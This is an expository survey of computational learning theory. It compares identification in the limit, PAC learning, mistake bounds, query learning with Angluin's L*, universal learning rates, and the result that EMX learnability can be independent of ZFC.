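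The halving and optimal algorithms may have to track an enormous list of concepts. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm avoids this for rules that join attributes with "or", such as "has a mane or roars". It keeps one weight for each of the n attributes, starting at 1, and predicts "yes" when the weights of the attributes present add up to more than n/2. After a wrong "no" it doubles those weights, and after a wrong "yes" it sets them to zero. If the target rule uses k attributes, Winnow makes at most 2k log<sub>2</sub> n + 2 mistakes. The bound is 62 for a rule with three relevant attributes out of 1,024, and only 122 for three out of about a million.

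A learner can reduce its expected number of mistakes by tossing coins, since the adversary must fix the label without knowing how the coin will land. With two concepts that disagree on one example, a coin toss reduces the expected number from 1 to 1/2. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives a probabilistic version of the Littlestone dimension that equals the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes for every class.

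The optimal algorithm is generally improper, and requiring a proper learner can greatly increase the number of mistakes. Suppose each concept contains exactly one of a million strings. A learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, but it is improper because no concept in the class labels every string "no". A deterministic proper learner must always guess some string, and the adversary can present that string with the label "no". This can force 999,999 mistakes in a row, each on a different string. Randomisation avoids most of these extra mistakes. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) proves that a randomised proper learner can keep its expected number of mistakes over T rounds within a constant multiple of L log T, where L is the Littlestone dimension.

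### Learning by asking questions

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question that a learner might ask a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given example belongs to the target. An equivalence query proposes a hypothesis, and the teacher answers "yes" or gives a counterexample, an example on which the hypothesis and the target differ. The learner must stop with an exactly correct hypothesis whichever counterexamples it gets, whereas Gold's learner need not detect when it has converged.

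Littlestone showed that equivalence queries and mistakes are nearly interchangeable, as long as the learner may propose hypotheses outside the class. An online learner that makes at most M mistakes can propose its current predictions as a hypothesis and treat each counterexample as a mistake, so it needs at most M + 1 queries. Conversely, an online learner can predict with a query learner's current hypothesis and return each misclassified example to the query learner as a counterexample.

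Eleven equivalence queries are therefore enough for the 1,024 segments, but no fixed number is enough for C. A learner can still identify every target in C by proposing N first. If N is wrong, the counterexample k limits how many more queries the learner needs. Membership queries alone are not enough, because after any finite number of "yes" answers the target could be N or a long segment.

The best-known query algorithm, Angluin's L* (1987), learns regular languages by constructing finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. L* identifies every regular language exactly using membership and equivalence queries, although no learner can identify all of them from text.

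L* relies on the fact that two strings can lead to the same state only if no ending distinguishes them, meaning that whatever ending one adds to both, the results are both in the language or both outside it. The learner keeps a set of access strings, one for each state it has found, and a set of test endings that distinguish them. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, presents the algorithm in roughly these steps:

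1. Start with the empty string as the only access string and the only test ending.
2. Extend each access string by each letter of the alphabet, and use membership queries to look for an access string that behaves the same way on every test ending. If there is none, make the extended string a new access string. Repeat until every extension has a match.
3. Build an automaton whose states are the access strings and whose moves follow the matches. The accepting states are the access strings that belong to the language. Propose this automaton in an equivalence query, and stop if the answer is "yes".
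4. Otherwise, take the counterexample and replace its first i letters with the access string for the state that the automaton reaches after reading them. Ask whether the result is in the language. When i is 0 the answer is the counterexample's true label, and when i is its full length the answer is the opposite, so a binary search can find a letter at which the answer changes. The access string just before that letter, extended by the letter, becomes a new access string. The rest of the counterexample becomes a new test ending. Return to step 2.

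Suppose the target consists of the strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first automaton has one state and rejects everything, and the teacher gives the counterexample *bbb*. Replacing its first letter with the empty string leaves *bb*, which is not in the language, so the learner adds the access string *b* and the test ending *bb*. The second automaton has two states and still rejects everything. If the teacher gives *bbb* again, the learner adds the access string *bb* and the test ending *b* in step 4. In step 2, the learner then finds that *bbb* matches none of the access strings, because it is in the language and they are not, and adds it as the fourth access string. The third automaton counts b's in a cycle of four, and the teacher answers "yes".

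If some test ending distinguishes two access strings, they must lead to different states of the target automaton. So if the smallest automaton for the target has m states, the learner never has more than m access strings and asks at most m equivalence queries. With s letters in the alphabet and counterexamples of length at most n, it asks at most about m<sup>2</sup>(1 + s) + m log<sub>2</sub> n membership queries. For 100 states, a two-letter alphabet and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, that is about 31,000 membership queries.

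*Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) cites Angluin's proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn automata from membership queries alone or from equivalence queries alone. For example, an automaton with 22 states can recognise a language containing a single string of 20 letters, each *a* or *b*, but a learner using only membership queries may have to try all but one of the 1,048,576 possible strings to find it. An equivalence query proposing the empty language would return that string, because it is the only counterexample.

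### Replacing the teacher with random examples

A teacher who could check a proposed automaton would usually have to know the target already. Angluin's substitute is to test each proposal on random labelled examples. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

examples, rounded up. If one of them contradicts the hypothesis, it serves as the counterexample. If none does, the learner stops and outputs the hypothesis.

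A hypothesis with error above ε passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2<sup>i</sup>. These probabilities sum to at most δ over all the tests, so the learner meets the PAC criterion. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 37 examples and the second takes 44. L* needs at most four tests for the four-state automaton, which take 190 examples in total. The eleven tests for the 1,024 segments take 792 examples, far more than the 30 that the direct argument for C requires, but the method works for any class with a query learner.

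L* still needs membership queries after this change, so it becomes a PAC learner with an extra source of information. Those queries are easy to answer when the target is a machine that can be run. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages* describes work on model learning, reviewed by Frits Vaandrager, in which the learner feeds inputs to hardware or software and observes the outputs. A set of test sequences replaces the equivalence queries. Getting answers from human experts can be harder. Angluin points out that a program learning to recognise tumours might have to produce simulated X-rays for an expert to classify. In some mathematical problems, a program can answer both membership and equivalence queries itself. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) constructs an algorithm that acts as both learner and teacher for languages defined by certain logical formulas.

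The conversion doesn't work in reverse, since C is PAC learnable but has no bound on equivalence queries. Exact identification is a stronger requirement, and a more useful one for some targets. In *Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs*, Cohen prefers it for learning recursive programs because it is unclear how often an approximately correct one would be useful.

### Rates that depend on the distribution

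A PAC bound must hold for the worst distribution at each sample size, and the worst distribution can change as the sample grows. The learner that identified C from an informant is an example. It guesses N until a number is labelled "no", and then guesses the segment just below the smallest number labelled "no" so far. If the target is I<sub>0</sub>, the number 5 has probability p, and 0 has the remaining probability, then the learner is wrong about 5 until 5 appears in the sample. Its expected error after n examples is therefore p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

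For p = 0.1, the expected error after 100 examples is less than 3 in a million. But if p = 1/(n + 1), the expected error after n examples is about 0.37/n. The error therefore falls exponentially for each fixed p, while the maximum over all p falls only in proportion to 1/n.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, argue that the first kind of guarantee is closer to practice, where the source of the data usually stays the same while the learner collects more of it. In their definition, a class is learnable at rate R if there is one learner such that, for every distribution that the class can fit with error arbitrarily close to zero, there are constants K and k with

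expected error after n examples ≤ K · R(kn) for every n.

This definition requires a single learner for all distributions, but the constants can depend on the distribution. "Universal" refers only to the distributions, because the class is fixed in advance, unlike in the later discussion of learners that succeed under every data process for which success is possible.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that every class of at least three concepts has one of exactly three optimal rates:

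| Optimal rate | Which classes have it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e<sup>−n</sup> | Those with no infinite Littlestone tree | C |
| Linear, 1/n | Those with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | Half-lines (all real numbers from some point t upwards) |
| Arbitrarily slow | Those with an infinite VCL tree | All sets of natural numbers |

An infinite Littlestone tree is a complete mistake tree of infinite depth in which every finite path fits some concept in the class. A class can have infinite Littlestone dimension without having such a tree. For example, C has complete mistake trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, because after the answer "no" to the first number k, only k segments remain. Half-lines do have an infinite tree, because the adversary can ask about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining interval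 forever.

A VCL (VC-Littlestone) tree has one point at the top node, two points at each node on the next level, three at each node on the level after that, and so on. Each node has a branch for every possible labelling of its points, and again each finite path must be fitted by some concept in the class. Along any path, the class shatters larger and larger sets.

The learner described above achieves an exponential rate on C for every distribution. If the target is N, the learner is always right. If the target is I<sub>j</sub>, let q be the probability of the smallest number above j that has positive probability. (If there is no such number, the error is always zero.) Once that number has appeared, the learner's guess differs from the target only on numbers of probability zero, so its expected error after n examples is at most (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

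No learner can do better than an exponential rate if the class contains two concepts that agree on an example x but disagree on another example y. Suppose x and y each have probability 1/2. With probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, all n training examples are x. The learner then has to guess the label of y, so its expected error is at least 1/2<sup>n+2</sup> for one of the two target concepts.

Any learner that outputs a consistent concept from a class of finite VC dimension is a PAC learner, subject to the measurability condition. Universal rates, however, depend on which consistent concept the learner chooses. If the target is N and each number i has probability 1/2<sup>i+1</sup>, the learner that guesses I<sub>m</sub> always misses the numbers larger than any it has seen, and its expected error is roughly 0.7/n. Bousquet and colleagues give a more extreme case, a class that can be learned at an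 exponential rate but on which some learners that always output a consistent concept converge arbitrarily slowly.

Their general method for exponential rates starts from an online learner. If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some online learner makes only finitely many mistakes on every sequence, as in the strategy for C. On random data this learner eventually reaches a hypothesis with zero error, but the time it takes is random. So the method divides the data into batches, runs the online learner on each, and takes a majority vote. If the batches are long enough for each run to succeed with probability above 3/4, the chance that the vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of batches. The right batch length depends on the distribution, so the method estimates it from the data.

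If a class has an infinite Littlestone tree, no learner can guarantee a rate faster than 1/n for every distribution. This can be shown by choosing a random path down the tree and giving the examples along it rapidly shrinking probabilities. For infinitely many n, some example of probability about 1/n has probably not appeared in a sample of size n, and neither has any example below it on the path. The learner can then only guess its label, so the expected error is of order 1/n. With an infinite VCL tree, the probability at each level can be spread over many unseen points, so the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

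Classes with arbitrarily slow rates are still learnable. Every class that meets the theory's mild measurability condition has a learner whose expected error tends to zero under every distribution that the class can fit. For the class of all sets of natural numbers, memorising the labels is enough. But for any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution under which the learner's error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

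A class that isn't PAC learnable can have an exponential rate. Divide the positive integers into blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on, and let the concepts be all the subsets of single blocks. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But each target is finite, and a learner that outputs the set of positive examples seen so far has no error once it has seen every member of the target with positive probability. Its expected error falls exponentially, at a speed set by the rarest of these members. Half-lines, by contrast, are PAC learnable, with VC dimension 1, but have only a linear rate.

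Benedek and Itai proposed a compromise in which the number of examples may depend on the target but not on the distribution. Bousquet and colleagues report that a class can be learned in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. The class of all finite unions of intervals is an example.

With a universal rate, the user can't compute a sufficient number of examples in advance, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. For C, q can be arbitrarily small. If q is one in a billion, an exponential rate gives no practical assurance that a learner has found the exact target after a million examples.

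### Universal rates with noisy labels

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) found the same three rates for problems with any fixed number of labels. Noise changes the picture more. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extend the theory to agnostic learning, where the rate describes the learner's expected excess error over the best concept in the class. There are now four optimal rates:

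- Finite classes with at least two concepts have the exponential rate e<sup>−n</sup>.
- Infinite classes with no infinite Littlestone tree have the rate e<sup>−o(n)</sup>. For any exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner achieves it, but none achieves a truly exponential rate under every distribution.
- Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the rate o(n<sup>−1/2</sup>). The excess error shrinks faster than 1/√n under every distribution, but no particular faster rate is possible for all of them.
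- Classes with an infinite VCL tree still require arbitrarily slow rates.

C therefore drops from an exponential rate to one just short of it, while half-lines drop from 1/n to slightly better than 1/√n.

The simplest agnostic learner, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks a concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample, and it can't match all of these rates. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that ERM's rate is always e<sup>−n</sup>, o(n<sup>−1/2</sup>) or arbitrarily slow. No learner achieves e<sup>−n</sup> on C when labels are noisy, so ERM's rate there is at best o(n<sup>−1/2</sup>), much slower than the nearly exponential rate that other learners reach.

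## Where the models disagree, and the search for a single one

The running example C consists of the initial segments I<sub>n</sub> = {0, 1, ..., n} and the set N of all natural numbers. C is easy to learn in some models and impossible to learn in others.

| Model | Is C learnable? | Reason or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identification from text | No | N has no tell-tale |
| Identification from text with two guesses at a time | Yes | One guess is N and the other is a segment |
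| Identification from informant | Yes | The numbers labelled "no" reveal the segment |
| PAC learning | Yes | The VC dimension is 1, and 30 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 |
| Agnostic PAC learning | Yes | The VC dimension is 1 |
| Online learning with a mistake bound | No | The Littlestone dimension is infinite, although some learner's mistakes always stop |
| Exact learning from equivalence queries | Yes | No fixed number of queries is enough |
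| Exact learning from membership queries alone | No | "Yes" answers never rule out N or the long segments |
| Universal rates | Yes | The rate is exponential, or just short of it when labels are noisy |

Generation in the limit does not apply to C, because the segments are finite.

### Six small classes

A class can be learnable or unlearnable under each of identification from text, PAC learning and mistake bounds, which gives eight possible combinations. On a countable domain, every class with a mistake bound is PAC learnable, because its VC dimension is never larger than its Littlestone dimension. This rules out two of the combinations, and the other six all occur among simple classes of sets of numbers.

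| Class | Identifiable from text? | PAC learnable? | Mistake bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty set and every set with one member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The initial segments without N | Yes | Yes | No |
| All finite sets | Yes | No | No |
| N and every set missing exactly one number | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| All finite sets and N | No | No | No |

A learner that guesses the set of numbers seen so far identifies every finite set of numbers in the limit from text. But the class of finite sets has infinite VC dimension, because for any labelling of any d numbers, the ones labelled positive form a finite set. No fixed number of random examples is therefore enough to PAC learn the class.

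This disagreement comes from the success criterion, not from random sampling. Gold's learner can wait for the last member of the target to appear, while the PAC criterion fixes the number of examples in advance, regardless of the target's size. If the number of examples may grow with the target, a learner can handle all the finite sets from random examples, because the sets with at most s members have VC dimension s.

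The class containing N and every subset of N missing exactly one number gives the opposite result. An online learner predicts "yes" until it is wrong about some number k. The target must then be the set missing k, so the learner makes no more mistakes. The Littlestone and VC dimensions are both 1.

No learner identifies this class from text. An adversary can defeat any learner as follows:

1. It withholds 0 and shows 1, 2, 3, ... until the learner guesses "everything except 0". If that never happens, the learner has failed on that set.
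2. It shows 0, withholds the next number that has not yet appeared, and shows the numbers after it in order until the learner guesses "everything except" the withheld number. Again, if that never happens, the learner has failed.
3. It shows the withheld number and repeats step 2 with a new one.

If every stage ends, every number eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for N. The learner changes its guess infinitely often on this text, so it fails on N. As with Gold's theorem, the argument covers every function from data to guesses.

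The results differ here because the learners receive different data. One negative example identifies the target, and the online learner gets one as soon as it needs it, whereas a text contains none. The success criterion also matters. If the target is missing k and k never comes up, the online learner can go on believing that the target is N without any penalty, but Gold's learner has to find out that k is missing. A generator has a weaker task and can succeed on this class from a text.

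C and the class of initial segments without N are PAC learnable but have no finite mistake bound, because an online adversary can keep choosing examples that halve the remaining segments, and random draws cannot. The last class in the table is not learnable in any of the models. Gold's theorem rules out identification in the limit, and because the class contains all the finite sets, its VC dimension is infinite, which rules out both PAC learning and a finite mistake bound.

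### Exchanging "yes" and "no"

Replacing every set in the table's first class with its complement gives the fourth class, since the empty set becomes N and {k} becomes N without k. This only swaps "yes" and "no" in each labelling of a set of points, so the VC and Littlestone dimensions stay the same. But the first class can be identified from text and the fourth cannot, because a text contains only members of the set.

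The same exchange rescues C. The complements of its members are the empty set and the sets {n, n + 1, n + 2, ...} for n ≥ 1. A learner can guess the empty set until a number appears, and after that guess everything from the smallest number seen so far upwards. (A text for the empty set has to consist of blanks.)

This asymmetry is easy to overlook. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes Lean proofs that PAC learnability does not imply a mistake bound and that identifiability from text does not imply PAC learnability. But its informal commentary, which Lean does not check, includes the false claim that the one-member sets and the empty set together cannot be identified from text. A learner can identify them by guessing the empty set until a number k appears, and then guessing {k}. One exercise is to prove that the class of sets missing only finitely many numbers is identifiable from text,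 which is false because that class contains the fourth class in the table. The commentary also calls PAC, online and Gold-style learning pairwise incomparable, although a proof elsewhere in the same work shows that a mistake bound implies PAC learnability.

### Is there a Church-Turing thesis for learning?

The theory of computation once faced a similar question about its central concept. Papazov and Flammarion recount that in 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an "effective procedure" to decide which logical sentences are provable. Nobody made much progress for almost a decade, partly because the term had no mathematical definition. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed very different definitions, one based on rewriting formulas and the other on an abstract machine. Both turned out to define the same functions, as has every reasonable definition since. This agreement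 is the main evidence for the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that these definitions capture the informal idea of an effective procedure.

If independent definitions of learning had coincided in the same way, we would have good reason to think that "learnable" names one property. The six classes show that three of the best-known definitions do not coincide. A thesis might still hold within a narrower family of models, and the variants of PAC learning are the best candidate.

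### The variants of PAC learning that agree

After 1984, researchers published many versions of Valiant's model that differed in their details. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, gave conditions under which these versions make the same classes learnable in polynomial time. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, states their theorem in a convenient form. A learner may

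- receive one batch of examples and nothing else, or receive ε and δ and draw examples one at a time;
- know an upper limit s on the size of the target's description, or not know it;
- toss coins, or be deterministic;
- always halt, or only usually halt.

If a class is learnable with a given kind of hypothesis under one permitted combination, it is learnable with that kind under all of them. The theorem covers a learner that draws its own examples without knowing s only if that learner is not required to always halt. Such a learner has to try larger and larger values of s, testing each hypothesis on fresh examples, and unlucky draws can keep it running.

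The proof converts a learner that needs to know ε, δ and s into one that receives only a batch of m examples. If the first learner uses at most s/(εδ) examples and steps, the second can run it with s = y and ε = δ = 1/y, where y is the largest whole number with y<sup>3</sup> ≤ m. With a million examples, y is 100, so the second learner works for every target of size up to 100, with error and failure probability each at most 0.01. More examples extend the guarantee to larger targets and smaller values of ε and δ, so the second learner never has to be told these settings.

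The equivalence also covers models in which the learner outputs no hypothesis. Warmuth's *Towards Representation Independence in PAC Learning* describes the prediction model, where the learner sees labelled random examples and then predicts the label of one new example. The learner succeeds if the overall probability of a wrong prediction is at most ε. A PAC learner achieves this by setting both its error and its failure probability to ε/2. Conversely, a predictor together with its sample amounts to a hypothesis, since it assigns a label to every possible new example. If the error of this hypothesis, averaged over samples, is at most εδ, it can exceed ε with probability at most δ, or the average would be higher. So a predictor that is wrong at most 0.5 percent of the time gives a PAC learner for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

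For at least some classes, learnability is also equivalent to a form of simplicity. An Occam algorithm quickly finds a hypothesis that always fits its sample, and the VC dimension of its possible outputs grows more slowly than the sample. Blumer and colleagues proved that every class with an Occam algorithm is PAC learnable in polynomial time. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a converse for classes closed under exception lists, such as decision trees and finite automata. In these classes, one can change a concept's labels on any finite set of points and get another concept in the class without much extra work.

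Their construction runs the PAC learner on random draws from the m sample points, with ε set to m<sup>−1/(k+1)</sup> for a suitable constant k. With high probability the hypothesis misclassifies at most m<sup>k/(k+1)</sup> of the points, and the algorithm adds these to the hypothesis as exceptions. For k = 1 and m = 10,000, that means at most 100 exceptions. Board and Pitt's bound on the complexity of the output depended on δ, unlike the one in the original definition, and Keinath-Esmail removed this dependence.

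On finite domains, even the gap between PAC learning and mistake bounds narrows. Blum points out that for strings of n bits, any class learnable from polynomially many examples also has a polynomial mistake bound, if computing time doesn't matter. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma a class of VC dimension d contains at most (2<sup>n</sup> + 1)<sup>d</sup> concepts. The halving algorithm therefore makes at most d(n + 1) mistakes. For the segments of the numbers below 1,024, where n = 10 and d = 1, this bound is 11, while the true figure is 10.

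On a finite domain, every class is identifiable from text, PAC learnable and learnable with a mistake bound, so the disagreements about what is learnable arise only on infinite domains. The number of examples or mistakes involved can still differ greatly on a finite domain. For the million initial segments of the numbers below a million, 30 random examples are enough for PAC learning with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and an online adversary can force 19 mistakes. For the class of all sets of those numbers, PAC learning with the same ε and δ takes at least 710,000 examples. On an infinite domain, these large differences become differences in whether learning is possible at all.

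### The limits of the agreement

The equivalence theorem holds the kind of hypothesis fixed, and changing it can change whether a class counts as learnable. Warmuth gives a class of logical formulas that, under a standard assumption about computing time, a fast learner can learn only by outputting formulas of another form. The way the targets are described also matters, because the number of examples may grow with the length of the target's description. Some regular languages have far shorter descriptions as nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible moves at each step, than as deterministic ones. Warmuth therefore regards the question of whether regular languages are polynomially learnable as not well specified.

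More surprisingly, the agreement does not extend to the model in Valiant's own paper, where the learner receives positive examples, can ask questions and must avoid false positives. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that strictly fewer classes are learnable in this model than in modern PAC learning.

C is still learnable under Valiant's original rules, because its simple PAC learner uses only positive examples and never goes beyond the target. The class containing N and every set missing exactly one number is not learnable under those rules, although a PAC learner can learn it by answering "everything" until it sees a negative example. Suppose the target is N, a learner uses at most m examples and questions combined, and the positive examples are spread evenly over a set of many more than m numbers. To cover most of that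 set, the hypothesis must include many numbers that the learner has neither seen nor asked about. If the target were missing one of those numbers, the learner would probably have received the same data, and its hypothesis would contain a false positive, which the rules forbid.

Without the questions, a class is learnable in this model if and only if its intersection closure, the class of all finite intersections of its members, has finite VC dimension. Half-planes fail this test because their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that learns half-planes, and their counterparts in any number of dimensions, by asking questions. They also show that, on finite domains, a class is learnable with questions if and only if, for any set of positive examples, there is a short series of questions whose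 answers guarantee that all of those examples are positive. Adding to the learner's powers or restricting its errors can therefore change which classes are learnable, even among models that people have called by the same name.

### Different questions

One reply is that the models serve different purposes. PAC learning is about how many examples a user should collect before relying on a hypothesis. A mistake bound gives the maximum number of errors that someone who must act from the first day will make while learning. Identification in the limit is about whether a method of inquiry will ever settle on the truth. On this view, the verdicts on C don't conflict, because they concern different properties of C.

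*Logic and Learning* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, 1990) expresses PAC learning and identification in the limit in the same logical language. The target is a set of objects, and the hypothesis is a formula that describes it, such as "x has exactly two predecessors". In one example, a learner receives facts about the positive integers and their order, with labels showing which integers belong to the target. It can identify in the limit every set that is finite or omits only finitely many integers. The class of all such sets has infinite VC dimension, so it isn't PAC learnable. The shared language makes the models easier to compare, but a class can still be learnable under one and not the other.

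The models also measure difficulty with different kinds of quantity. In PAC learning the measure is a number of examples that depends on ε and δ, and in online learning it is a single whole number. For identification in the limit, Rūsiņš Freivalds and Carl Smith used ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers, to limit how often the learner changes its guess. With the sets {n, n + 1, n + 2, ...}, for example, no number fixed in advance limits the changes, but once the first number k appears in the text, at most k more changes can follow. The limit for this class is therefore the first infinite ordinal, ω, which drops to a finite number when the data begin.

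The reply refutes the idea that one model must be right and the others wrong. It also implies that "learnable" has no meaning apart from the models, and in this respect learnability is unlike computability. Efficient computation may be a better comparison. Papazov and Flammarion note that the extended Church-Turing thesis, which says that all physically realisable computers agree on what can be computed efficiently, is less widely accepted than the original. There is less reason to expect definitions to agree when they take resources into account, and every definition of learning has to refer to data.

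### One general setting

Another way to unify the field is to find a setting that contains the other problems and characterise learnability there. Vapnik proposed such a setting, with a set of hypotheses, an unknown distribution that produces data points, and a loss function that measures how badly each hypothesis does on each point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a hypothesis whose average loss is within ε of the lowest in the set. In classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In regression it might be the squared difference between a prediction and the true value, and in clustering the distance from a point to the nearest of several chosen centres.

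In binary classification, learnability, finite VC dimension and uniform convergence are equivalent. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* describes how Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that this equivalence fails in the general setting, where some learnable problems lack uniform convergence. For example, suppose the hypotheses are all sets of numbers, with a loss of 1/2 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, plus one extra hypothesis whose loss is always 0. A learner that always chooses the extra hypothesis is optimal without looking at any data. But for any sample from a large set, some of the other hypotheses fit the sample perfectly and are wrong almost everywhere else, so their average losses on the sample can be far below their true averages.

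This cannot happen in ordinary classification, because the labels might be the exact opposite of any given hypothesis's predictions. The trouble arises when the loss function lets a learner ignore the hypotheses whose averages are hard to estimate. The blueprint's commentary attributes it to real-valued losses in general, which is too broad, since uniform convergence still works for many regression problems with bounded losses.

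Stability takes the place of uniform convergence. A learner is stable if replacing one training example with another hardly changes the quality of its output. If the output is the average of m numbers between 0 and 1, for example, replacing one of them moves it by at most 1/m. Stability guarantees that the loss on the training data is a fair guide to the true loss. When a fresh example replaces one in the training data, the new hypothesis does about as well on the old example as the old hypothesis did, even though the new hypothesis was learned without it. A learner that is stable and nearly minimises the loss on its sample therefore comes close to the best possible loss. Unlike a dimension, stability is a property of a learner, so one cannot determine it from the class by looking for a shattered set.

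A dimension can fail to characterise learnability in more ordinary settings too. When there are more than two labels, the Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given two different labels so that every way of choosing between them, point by point, matches some concept. In 2022, Nataly Brukhim and colleagues found a class with infinitely many labels that has Natarajan dimension 1 but is not PAC learnable. The DS dimension does characterise learnability with infinitely many labels. So it was reasonable to look for a better dimension when one failed, and the question was whether any dimension would work for the general setting as a whole.

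### Estimating the maximum

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that the answer is no, using a problem they called "estimating the maximum" (EMX). Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, explains it with their example of a website choosing an advertisement. Each advertisement appeals to a known set of people. The site sees a random sample of its visitors and must pick an advertisement whose set has nearly the highest probability of containing the next visitor. In general, given a family of subsets of a domain X and a sample from an unknown distribution on X, the learner must output a member of the family whose probability is within ε of the maximum.

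In the hard case, the family consists of all finite subsets of X, and each distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points. Some finite set therefore always has probability 1, but the learner doesn't know which. Outputting the sample is not enough, because if the probability is spread evenly over a million points, a sample of 100 covers at most 0.01 percent of it.

When X is N, the learner for C solves the problem by outputting {0, 1, ..., m}, where m is the largest number in the sample. Three examples are enough for this set to capture more than two thirds of the probability, with a chance of failure below one third. This works because each natural number has only finitely many numbers before it. The points between 0 and 1 cannot be ordered this way because there are too many to list.

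Whether a learner exists for those points depends on how many there are. Two sets have the same size, or cardinality, if their members can be paired off. The size of N is called ℵ<sub>0</sub>, and the next larger infinite sizes are ℵ<sub>1</sub>, ℵ<sub>2</sub> and so on. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the set of points between 0 and 1 has size ℵ<sub>1</sub>. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute it.

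### From learning to compression to cardinality

The proof turns the learner into a compression scheme, much as in PAC learning. One player receives m + 1 points and passes on m of them. The other player must name a finite set that contains all m + 1. For N, passing on one point out of two is enough, because the first player passes on the larger number n and the second names {0, 1, ..., n}.

A learner can be turned into such a scheme. Suppose that from d examples it captures more than two thirds of the probability, with probability at least two thirds, and let m be 3d/2, rounded up. Given m points, the second player names those points and everything the learner would output on any d of them. If this failed for some set of m + 1 points, whichever point was left out, then under the uniform distribution on that set the learner's output would contain none of the points it hadn't seen. It would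 capture at most d of the m + 1 points, which is less than two thirds and contradicts the learner's guarantee. Conversely, applying a scheme repeatedly shrinks a sample of any size to m points, and compression to a fixed size implies learnability.

If X has size ℵ<sub>1</sub>, two points out of three are enough. The axiom of choice gives an ordering of X in which each point has only countably many points before it, and a list of those earlier points for each point. The first player sends z, the last of the three points in this order, and whichever of the other two comes later on z's list. The second player names z and every point on its list up to and including the other point received. This set is finite and contains the third point. The same idea works for ℵ<sub>2</sub> with three points out of four, and so on.

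Larger infinite sets need schemes that keep more points. Suppose a set X has a scheme that keeps k points out of k + 1, and let Y be an infinite subset of smaller size. The second player answers each message with a finite set, so the answers to all messages made of points from Y together contain no more points than Y has, and some point x of X lies outside all of them. If the first player receives k points of Y together with x, the message must include x, because otherwise the answer would miss it. Because x is fixed, the players can leave it out of the message, which gives a scheme for Y that keeps only k − 1 points out of k. If X were too large for its scheme, repeating this step would end with a scheme for an infinite set that keeps no points. A single finite set would then have to contain every point of that infinite set, which is impossible.

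The finite subsets of X are therefore EMX learnable if and only if X is finite or has size ℵ<sub>k</sub> for some finite k. ZFC cannot settle whether this condition holds when X is the set of points between 0 and 1. It is consistent with that set having size ℵ<sub>1</sub>, which would mean a learner exists, and also with its size being larger than every ℵ<sub>k</sub>, which would rule one out.

The result also rules out anything like a VC dimension for EMX. Finitely many points and finitely many concepts are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least d. Ben-David and colleagues defined a general notion of dimension with this finite character and proved that no such dimension can be finite for every EMX-learnable class and infinite for every other class. Intuitively, no finite check can distinguish the finite subsets of N from the finite subsets of a much larger set, since every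 finite pattern of points and sets in one family also occurs in the other. Yet the first family is learnable, and the second is unlearnable if the larger set has cardinality greater than every ℵ<sub>k</sub>.

### Functions without algorithms

The learner in these proofs can be any function from samples to finite sets, and its existence may depend on an ordering of the real numbers that nobody can describe. Ben-David and colleagues traced the undecidability to allowing any function as a learner. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hart (2019) showed that the problem has a definite answer if the learner must be a reasonably well-behaved function.

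If a compression scheme depends continuously on the points, a small enough shift in them cannot change which one the first player leaves out. Shifting only the omitted point then produces infinitely many samples with the same message, but the second player's finite answer can cover only finitely many of them. Hart extended this argument to all Borel measurable functions, which include the continuous functions, limits of sequences of them, limits of those limits, and so on. No Borel measurable learner exists, whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true, and Hart suggested changing the title "Learnability can be undecidable" to "EMX learning is impossible".

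Taylor makes a related objection, that the proof uses nothing about the interval from 0 to 1 except the number of points in it. The interval's distances and usual order play no role, so the result is about abstract orderings. To Taylor, it looks more like a case where the definition happens to apply to something nobody wanted to learn than a gap in the concept of learning.

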